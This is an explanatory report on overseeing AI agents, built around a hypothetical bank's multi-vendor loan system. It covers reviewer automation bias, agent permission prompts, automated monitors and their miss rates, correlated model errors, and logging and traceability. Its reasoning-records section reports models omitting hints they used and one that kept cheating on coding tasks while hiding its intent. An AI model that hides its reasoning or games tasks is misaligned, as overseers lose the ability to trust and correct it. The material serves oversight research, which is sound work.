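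In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people chatting with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People could have achieved much of their success by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise going along with the model. People using this strategy add their own knowledge but show little ability to judge the model's reasoning. For example, a loan officer who knows that a local factory closed last week can improve an AI agent's recommendation, but may have nothing to add about how the agent weighed twelve months of bank statements.

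### When the recommendation discriminates

The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruitment and banking professionals, which the EDPS cites, comes closest to the bank's situation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of an investor's money to pay back, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers trained prediction models on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other inputs, and the "fair" models left these two out.

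In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 460 of them no AI, 474 the fair AI and 477 the generic AI. They paid all the participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They warned the generic AI group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Each AI recommendation came with a breakdown of how every characteristic had affected the applicant's grade.

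The warning did not visibly change how readily participants followed the AI. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI, while those using the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, discriminated against women and Italians. However, participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than those without AI, although most would have earned more by always following it.

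Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The bank's officers could ignore enough good advice to lose the gain in accuracy and still pick up enough of a bad pattern to discriminate. A reviewer looking at one pair of applicants also can't see the pattern, because it only appears across many decisions.

Other hiring and sentencing experiments found similar effects on bias. At the University of Washington, participants chose three of five candidates for interview over four rounds, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices mirrored the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which a risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate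 and in some conditions widened racial disparity. The same work mentions a study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. A tool's influence in its first months may therefore not predict its influence after two years.

In follow-up interviews and workshops for the Joint Research Centre study, the professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Loan officers have the same problem, since defaults take months or years to appear and wrong refusals stay hidden. Without that feedback, officers learn very little from practice about which recommendations to doubt.

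### What users of AI agents approve

Overseeing agents is a quicker and more repetitive task, since many agents ask permission before individual actions. The best field data comes from Anthropic and covers its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier post. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences more than errors in the plan, but people seem to give a plan more thought than a single command.

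Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let practically any code run.

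Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, users also interrupt the agent more often, from 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) among newcomers to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more steering.

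Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by customers' own agents. It calls such figures upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic also could not see what happened further down the chain. A bank's loan officer might review everything an agent did, and Anthropic's data would still show no human involvement.

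A 97% approval rate is weak evidence about detection if nearly all the commands are harmless. Anthropic tested detection directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, the kind of decline Bainbridge would have expected.

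The testers were not protecting their own projects, so professionals with something to lose might do better. Anthropic also sells the product and was arguing for fewer interruptions. But even if careful professionals actually caught three times as large a share of the dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He wants independent confirmation of the company's other claims, about resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

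Reviewing forty loan files differs from reviewing forty prompts because the officer has twelve minutes for each file, and each review ends in a decision about a person. But if the bank asked officers to approve each of the agent's 200,000 monthly actions, they would be in much the same position as the testers.

### Explanations, confidence scores and judging first

Explanations are the most popular aid, but the evidence that they help is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. The breakdowns in the Joint Research Centre study did not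 prevent discrimination either.

An explanation can fail if it describes the system's reasoning but gives the overseer nothing to check it against. "Refused because of a low credit score" may be accurate, but it is useless if the score is out of date. "Refused because of a missed payment in March 2023" gives a loan officer something to ask the applicant about. Some kinds of explanation may help more than the average suggests. The title of one parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), reports an improvement in fairness. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but that measure alone cannot distinguish blind agreement from justified agreement.

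Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, but it brought no advantage overall. At the bank, where the model is right 99% of the time, showing reviewers a case against every recommendation could easily do more harm through false alarms than good through caught errors. It might be worthwhile for files that already look doubtful.

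Open-ended checking can make people more confident in wrong answers. In their second study, participants researched the model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An officer who searches the file for evidence supporting an AI's answer will usually find some.

**Confidence scores** could in principle help officers by showing where errors are more common. Suppose the screen marks 1,000 of the 10,000 files as uncertain, and 70 of these (7%) contain wrong recommendations, out of 100 overall. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, the officers would catch 42 errors and wrongly flag about 47 files, so nearly half their flags would be right. The other 30 errors are in files marked as safe, a label that encourages officers to be less vigilant.

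How well a confidence display helps people catch errors depends on whether the system is less confident when it is wrong. One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and check how consistent its answers are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions. On those that a GPT model and a Claude model both got wrong with the same answer, both had answered consistently, so a display based on consistency would have shown high confidence in the wrong answers. Confidence can also mislead when components come from different vendors. Vendor A's model might report high confidence in its reading of vendor C's score, but that figure would not include the chance that the score itself is wrong.

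**Judging first** means the overseer records a decision before seeing the AI's answer. This should reduce anchoring, the pull of a number or answer one has already seen. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Recchia and colleagues also collected estimates before participants talked to the model, but they did this in every group, so the effect of judging first cannot be determined from their study.

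If the bank's officers judged every application first, they would have to assess all 10,000 by hand, which would remove most of the reason to buy an agent. Having them judge a random few percent first seems more sensible. This would give them the practice they need according to Bainbridge's argument, and give the bank independent judgements to compare with the agent's.

### Workload and the cost of saying no

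There is better evidence for limiting reviewers' workload than for giving them explanations, though most of it is indirect. Reviews cited by Recchia and colleagues found that automation bias grows with mental load, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. These results don't establish how many loan files a reviewer can safely check per day. A bank would have to work that out by comparing the share of errors its reviewers catch at different workloads, and then hire accordingly.

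Choosing what to check may matter as much as checking less. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants preferred to look for mistakes typical of the AI and to focus on borderline cases where one point could change the outcome. Loan officers could similarly focus on applications just below the approval line, as long as someone also checks a sample of the rest.

The amount of work required after flagging an error also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one. The extra step made people more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor was participants' attitude to AI, which the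 researchers had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics detected errors more reliably than enthusiasts did.

This finding applies to vendor B's review screen if accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification. The bank needs reasons for overrides, but it could ask for a brief reason first and the details later, or also ask for reasons for some acceptances. Hiring only sceptics would be a mistake because, at a base rate of 1%, someone who doubts everything could raise many false alarms. Participants in an experiment with frequent errors had less opportunity to raise them.

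### Automated monitors

A monitor is software, often a second AI model, that checks an agent's actions or outputs and blocks or flags suspicious ones. In Anthropic's comparison, the monitor in Claude Code blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and session length made no difference. Anthropic made the monitor the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

As with human reviewers, making a monitor stricter catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor with a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first stage blocked. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the same rates held for the bank's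 200,000 actions a month, and nearly all of them were harmless, the second stage would cut false blocks from about 17,000 to about 800. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

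The monitor receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so that commentary cannot sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which keeps out instructions an attacker may have planted there. This design is relevant to human reviewers too, because a loan officer usually starts with the agent's fluent summary of the file and may not read beyond it.

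If the bank uses both an officer and a monitor, how much it gains depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose officers miss 40% of wrong recommendations and the monitor misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so 12 of the 100 errors get through each month. If the officers miss every error the monitor misses, 30 get through, as many as with the monitor alone. The bank can't tell from the two miss rates which case it is in.

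Anthropic's published numbers allow this check for its own test. The testers refused 6 commands that the monitor allowed, and the monitor blocked 800 that the testers approved. Both therefore missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. The difference is small only because the testers missed so many commands overall. They caught about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the monitor, well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the commands the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The 5% is the relevant figure for a person whose job is to catch what the monitor misses, although it rests on six refusals.

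Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Models from different vendors, same mistakes

A monitor bought from a different company than the model it checks may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs matched about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second dataset with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

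Changing vendors helped little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often in the first dataset and 7 in the second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity. A bank that replaces both its agent's model and its monitor with the best available versions could therefore have fewer errors in total, but a larger share that neither model notices.

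When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company or family, so it is still worth using a grader from a different vendor.

Some of the overlap may come from the questions, since models will agree on a tempting wrong option even if they have nothing special in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* used a stricter comparison that allowed for each model's habits in choosing answers. Four models all got 6 of the 46 questions wrong, and the overlap between vendors pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant in so small a sample. The cause hardly matters to the bank, because a payslip with a confusing layout that misleads A's model may also mislead the monitor's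 model.

All these studies concern models that answer the same question from the same information. In a system with several vendors, shared information may be the bigger problem. If C's score is out of date, the agent, the monitor and the loan officer all start from the same wrong number, and would reach the same wrong decision even if they judged independently. A monitor that compares the score with the applicant's recent bank statements could catch the error even if it ran on A's own model. When choosing a monitor, the bank should first consider what information the monitor has that the agent lacks, and only then who made it. The bank can then test the monitor on errors that its officers have missed, or on errors inserted for the test.

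### Green's case against oversight rules

If people are this unreliable, a law that requires human oversight may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system it could not otherwise defend by adding a human reviewer, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when the system goes wrong. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review and reject the plan.

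Green wrote about governments, but a bank can use a reviewer in the same way. Its risk committee might hesitate to buy C's score because C won't explain it, then agree once someone proposes that a loan officer review every refusal. The promise of review makes the purchase possible, even though the officer catches few of the score's errors, for the reasons above.

Some reply that oversight sometimes works, so lawmakers should find out when. The Parliament Magazine article mentions people who took over from self-driving cars in time and child-welfare workers who corrected faulty algorithmic advice, and it calls for the EU to require tests of human oversight. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular case. People who make this reply accept most of Green's first step and his demand for evidence.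 They reject only the idea that the failures are general enough to condemn oversight as such, and the better results with experts on realistic tasks give their view some support.

Others object that Green considers only the errors people catch. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. An applicant may value these even when the decision stays the same. Like the right to a human decision, this is a stronger reason to review files when applicants ask than to review all 10,000 routinely.

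The value of a reviewed AI system also depends on the alternative. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but clearly better than people alone. If the bank's only other option is unaided officers, a reviewed AI system may well be an improvement even if the review is weak. Green's second step still applies if the bank bought a component that it would have refused without the review.

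His argument is most convincing where nobody has measured the oversight. If the bank finds that its officers catch 90% of misread payslips but almost none of the errors in C's score, it can reasonably count the officers as a safeguard against misread payslips. For the score, it would have to obtain the entries behind it, check them some other way or stop using the score, because an officer's approval does not protect against an error the officer cannot see.

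## What overseers can see across vendor boundaries

On 14 March the bank refuses a loan to a nurse with a steady income and no debts. The loan officer's screen shows a credit score of zero and a recommendation to refuse because of a very poor credit history, and the officer accepts the recommendation. Two weeks later the nurse complains, and the bank's lead engineer has to find out where the zero came from.

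The zero could mean that vendor C has no record of the nurse, that C has confused her with someone else, or that the score never arrived and some software entered a zero instead. The screen would look the same in all three cases. Suppose C calculated a score of 640 and sent it, but a slow connection at E, the hosting company, delayed it for four seconds. B's agent platform, which waits three seconds for an answer, entered a zero. A's model treated the zero as a real score and recommended refusal.

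### One refusal, five sets of records

Each vendor holds part of the explanation.

| Vendor | What its records contain about the nurse | What the bank can probably obtain |
|---|---|---|
| A (model) | The text the model received, including the zero, its answer and the model version | The same text, if the bank or B saved it |
| B (agent platform) | The agent's 20 actions in order, the missed deadline and the zero that B's software entered | Whatever B's dashboard displays or exports |
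| C (credit score) | The request, the score of 640, the time C sent it and the entries behind it | The score; the rest if C agrees |
| D (identity check) | A successful match, the document images and the strictness setting | "Match" or "no match" |
| E (hosting) | Connection times, errors and server load | Logs from the bank's own servers, and general status reports |

None of these records would worry the vendor that holds it. C sent a correct score, and E delivered it, though slowly. B's platform followed its settings, and A's model gave a sensible answer to the input it received. The error becomes visible only when someone compares C's 640 with B's zero.

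That is difficult because each company numbers its records in its own way. The engineer would have to match them by name and time, but the companies' clocks may differ by a few seconds, and the agent may have requested the score twice. The bank can avoid this by giving every application a random identifier that each vendor stores with its own records. Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, already provides a format for this, with one identifier for the whole job and another for the current step in the header of each request.

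With a shared identifier, the engineer can send C one number and ask for one record. The bank can also look for other cases of the same fault by matching B's missed deadlines to A's recommendations for all of March. It might find a dozen other applicants it refused because of a false zero, none of whom complained.

The bank's right to see a vendor's records depends largely on its contracts, not on the identifier. The identifier also stops working at the first vendor that drops it. If B's platform assigns a new number whenever it calls C, the bank can follow the application only as far as B. The bank depends less on its vendors if the calls to C and D pass through its own servers, where it can save every request and answer. Its engineers may have decided how to route those calls years ago, for convenience, when they connected the parts.

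### The accountability horizon and many hands

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about the connections beyond those. The bank, for example, may know that C buys payment histories from a telephone company, but it probably doesn't know which debt collector supplied the telephone company.

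The horizon also limits what the vendors can see. A may not know that anybody uses its model for loans, so its researchers have no reason to test what the model does with a credit score of zero. Even adjacent companies in the chain have incomplete information about each other. Cobbe and colleagues observe that companies that use a model typically have no access to the model itself, and often know little about how its developer trained and tested it.

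This makes an older difficulty worse. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government: when many officials contribute to a decision, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996, when a software company would usually combine other people's parts into one finished product. Cobbe and colleagues point out that suppliers now often run their parts themselves, as online services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw them.

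Better records would let overseers see more but would not settle who is responsible. Even if the engineer knew everything that happened to the nurse's application, the companies could still blame B for entering a zero, E for the delay or the bank for never checking B's settings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. It also gives three reasons why the user at the end of the chain may not learn of a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when the components interact, as with the false zero.

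Cobbe and colleagues go further and doubt that risk management suits such chains at all, because it requires knowing how a system was built and how people use it, and often no single company knows both. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for the bank, which knows its five vendors by name and can test the assembled system on its own files. It is more convincing for C's suppliers, which the bank cannot test and may never have heard of.

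They also note that a chain can differ each time it runs, so its full structure may be clear only afterwards. This is normal with agents. For example, the bank's agent might request a second identity check from D for one applicant but not for the next. A vendor diagram drawn at purchase therefore cannot replace a record of what happened on each file.

### Mapping the chain from public documents

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the industry's structure an outsider can reconstruct. They started with 36 model developers and ran Google searches for each, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from the more than 13,000 documents they collected. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they removed those that rarely appeared. When they checked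 50 randomly chosen relationships against the original pages, they confirmed 45 in full, found a mistake in one and could not check the other four.

Some entries describe supply chains a customer might not expect. In one, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. In another, IBM rents a model from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. A bank that buys a service from IBM or Microsoft could therefore depend on a model developer it has no contract with.

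A bank could use the map to look up A's main suppliers, but it would learn less about a small firm like C. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around large model developers. The map also only connects organisations, so the engineer can't use it to find out which component produced which number on 14 March.

Public documents are even less help with instructions that companies add to a model. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's input to steer the model's behaviour. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add a prompt but see only its own. Suppose B's platform tells the model to "be cautious with incomplete files" and the bank's prompt tells it to treat a score below 400 as high risk. Each instruction is reasonable, but together they could turn a missing score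 into a confident refusal, and the bank would see only its own prompt.

### What the transparency indices measure

Outsiders who can't see inside the companies can at least measure how much the companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores model developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how they build a model, its properties and release, and its use afterwards. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies. They asked the companies to report on their own practices and compiled the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

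The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36. Companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored higher than those that sell to consumers, which is mildly encouraging for a bank.

The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the index appears to show a sharp decline. Part of the decline comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several others stricter, and the set of companies also changed. Some of the decline is probably real, since Wan and colleagues found companies that had stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that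 Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Scores also partly reflect effort, because companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

No company was found to have adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A bank that chooses a model by its published test results may therefore pick one that did well because it had seen the answers. The bank's own files are a safer test of what a model can do.

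Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index covers products one step closer to the bank and gives no overall score. The researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each of 30 agents, partly by corresponding with the developers. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

Both indices measure public disclosure, so a vendor with a poor score may still give paying customers thorough documentation under a confidentiality agreement. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a vendor will explain a particular missed deadline. A bank can use the scores to decide which questions to ask before it buys, but they are a weak guide to what its engineers will be able to see later.

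### Documentation, inventories, logs and traces

The bank has four main kinds of record to draw on, and each would help with a different part of the nurse's case.

**Documentation** describes how a component should behave. A model card, for example, briefly reports a model's purpose, test results and known limits. B's manual may well mention the three-second deadline and the zero. If the engineer had read that page before launch, the bank might have changed the setting. But a manual can't show that the deadline passed on 14 March. Cobbe and colleagues consider such documents of limited help across a supply chain because they describe single points in it, and people need to know about the connections between those points.

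A **component inventory**, or bill of materials, lists the parts of a system with their versions and suppliers. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, can also describe AI models and datasets. If A announces that one version of its model misreads foreign payslips, the bank can look up in minutes which of its systems use that version. For the nurse, the inventory would list B's platform and C's score, but not how they interacted. An inventory also becomes wrong as soon as a vendor changes a part without telling the bank.

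An **event log** is a series of time-stamped entries about what a component did. B's log might include the entry "no answer from credit service, default value used". A log contains only what developers chose to record. If B's developers logged only failures and didn't count using a default value as a failure, that entry would not exist.

A **trace** uses the shared identifier to link the entries for one job across all the components that worked on it. With a trace, the engineer would see that C sent 640 but A's model received zero. A trace doesn't explain what happened inside a component, such as how C arrived at 640 or why A's model gave one number so much weight.

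Even if all four kinds of record were perfect, the bank might not have known that the refusal was wrong until the nurse complained. An engineer can trace any of the 10,000 applications, but someone has to decide which ones to trace.

### Two draft standards for logging

Until recently, each vendor decided what an AI system should log. Two standards in preparation would make logging more uniform. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and is meant to support the EU AI Act's logging requirements.

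Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor the European draft, prEN 18229-1, was final when Smith (2026) described their status on 5 June in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had just entered its enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on the text. Europe's standards organisations plan to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication this year.

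The 2025 draft of the international standard, circulated in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists a time, the source, the type of event, the data itself and a severity level as possible contents of a log entry. The events that trigger an entry can come from the system's operation, automated monitoring or human oversight, so an officer's override can go into the same log as a software error.

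The draft's most useful passages for a system with several vendors concern connections. It lists communication between the system and its components, and the use of external data, as possible sources of log data. It also requires logging functions to make events traceable to one another, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A vendor that finds it inconvenient to pass on an identifier could probably use those conditions to avoid doing so.

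The European draft is narrower about who needs to trace events. For the purposes of the AI Act, it defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working as intended. The definition leaves out the deployer, although the draft elsewhere lists monitoring by deployers among the purposes of logging. This omission matters little to the loan bank, which appears to be the provider as well. It would matter more to a bank that bought a finished loan system from another company.

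Where harm is irreversible, the European draft also requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For loans, that could be a long time, because a wrongly refused applicant may never find out. Logs take up storage, and the international draft warns that logging can also slow a system down and that developers often can't know what is worth recording until the system is running.

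Even a bank that follows both standards will mostly improve its own logs. The standards can lead its engineers to record that a score of zero arrived, but the explanation for the score may still be in B's and C's files.

### Silent changes and pinned versions

Overseers can't tell from records of single cases whether a component's behavior has changed, gradually or suddenly. A vendor can alter an online service without a visible change at the bank, because the address, price and answer format stay the same.

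In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy in telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to an earlier version of the test, which had used only prime numbers. The March model tended to answer "prime" and the June model "not prime", so a change of habit looked like a loss of ability. The bank should likewise test its model on both applicants it ought to approve and applicants it ought to refuse. If it tests only the first group, a model that becomes more generous to everyone will seem to have improved.

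**Version pinning** prevents some silent changes. The bank requests a specific dated version of A's model instead of using the general name, which always points to the newest version. But A will eventually retire the pinned version, and pinning it doesn't prevent changes to B's system prompt, C's formula or D's strictness setting. The bank would need to pin each of those too, and a credit score can't stay fixed in any case because its data should change every day.

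For everything the bank can't pin, it needs a fixed test set, meaning a collection of cases with known correct answers that it runs again at regular intervals. Suppose it assembles 200 difficult applications. The system gets 190 right in April (95%) and 180 right in May (90%). If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.026,

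or 2.6 percentage points. The fall of 5 points is about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. This is suggestive but not conclusive, and a bank that tested weekly by this standard could expect about three false alarms a year.

But both runs use the same 200 applications, so they are not independent samples. The engineer can compare the April and May results for each application and ignore those where the results match. If *b* applications went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, the difference, measured in standard errors, is approximately (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*). The same fall from 190 to 180 is therefore stronger evidence of a real change when fewer applications switched.

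| Right in April, wrong in May | Wrong in April, right in May | Size of the change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 9 | 1.9 |

The last row shows roughly what the engineer would see if the April and May errors were unrelated, in which case pairing adds nothing. Usually the same hard files cause errors in both months, so few applications switch and the paired comparison is much more sensitive. The pairs also give the engineer a list of files to read. If all ten new errors involve payslips in two currencies, the officers can watch for those while the bank talks to A.

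Language models can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed them. The bank should therefore run the set several times in April to learn how many applications get a different recommendation from one run to the next. It also has to choose difficult cases, because errors on ordinary files are rare. If 1% of recommendations on ordinary files are wrong, doubling the error rate would raise the expected number of errors in 200 files from two to four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without pairing, the bank would need about 1,200 ordinary files for that doubling to reach two standard errors.

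A failed test shows that something changed but not where. To narrow it down, the bank's engineers can save C's and D's answers from April and feed them to the agent again in May. If the new errors remain, the cause probably lies with A or B. The engineers can then send the saved inputs to A's model without going through B's platform. Replaying saved answers would not have caught the false zero, because saved answers always arrive on time. To find faults of that kind, the engineers have to delay or remove an answer on purpose.

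### Reasoning records

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This seems to be the record an overseer would most want, because it might reveal why the model recommended a refusal. Model developers monitor it for misconduct by their agents.

A model's written reasoning does not always include what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model had evidently used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why overseers can't rely on a plausible explanation alone.

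Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it is doing. In 2025 OpenAI reported that when researchers penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it kept cheating but mostly stopped writing about it. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning, but they don't always manage to. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the software that assigned rewards see Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The effect on how far that reasoning can be trusted is unclear.

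A deployer usually sees less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic generally give customers a summary at most, while customers who run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's on their own servers can read the full text. A summary can omit the odd sentence that would have alerted a reader, and B's platform may not pass on even the summary. The bank can't tell on its own whether A's reasoning records have become less reliable, so it depends on A to measure this and publish the result.

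In the nurse's case, full and honest reasoning would have been of limited use. It would have included the correct inference that a score of zero indicates a very high risk, but the score itself was false. An officer could use the reasoning as a hint about where to look, and then check the score against C's record.

### How much vendors should disclose

The bank's case for more disclosure is that it makes the decisions and answers to the applicants, but can't correct errors when other companies withhold the causes. Wan and colleagues also doubt that market forces will improve transparency on many of the topics they scored. Vendors have three serious objections.

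*Privacy* is the concern that most affects applicants. A complete trace of a loan application contains payslips, identity documents and perhaps details of an illness that explains a gap in someone's income. Each additional company that holds a copy increases the risk of a leak. A shared identifier adds to the privacy risk if C and D can use it to combine what they know about a person. The bank can reduce these risks by using a new random number for each application without sharing which applicant it refers to, and by logging that a document was read without storing its contents again. But storing less also limits what the bank can reconstruct a year later.

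Vendors also worry about security. If D explained exactly why it accepts or rejects a document, forgers would know what to improve. Detailed logs from five companies in one place would also attract thieves. These are good reasons to limit who can read the records, but weaker reasons for D not to tell the bank that a second surname caused a rejection.

Vendors also have *trade secrets* to protect. C's formula is most of what C has to sell, and competitors could use A's full reasoning text to train cheaper imitations of its model. The bank rarely needs either. It needs to see an outdated entry to correct it, and to know when C sent the 640 to explain the zero. A customer who collects enough scores and entries might in principle work out C's formula, but C could limit this risk by disclosing entries only for disputed cases.

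All three objections apply most to publishing the records and least to giving one customer the record of one case. The bank has an especially good claim to the messages its vendors exchanged about its applicants, since it paid for them and already holds some of them. In the nurse's case, two lines would have been enough, one showing that C sent a score of 640 and the other that B entered a zero one second before the score arrived.

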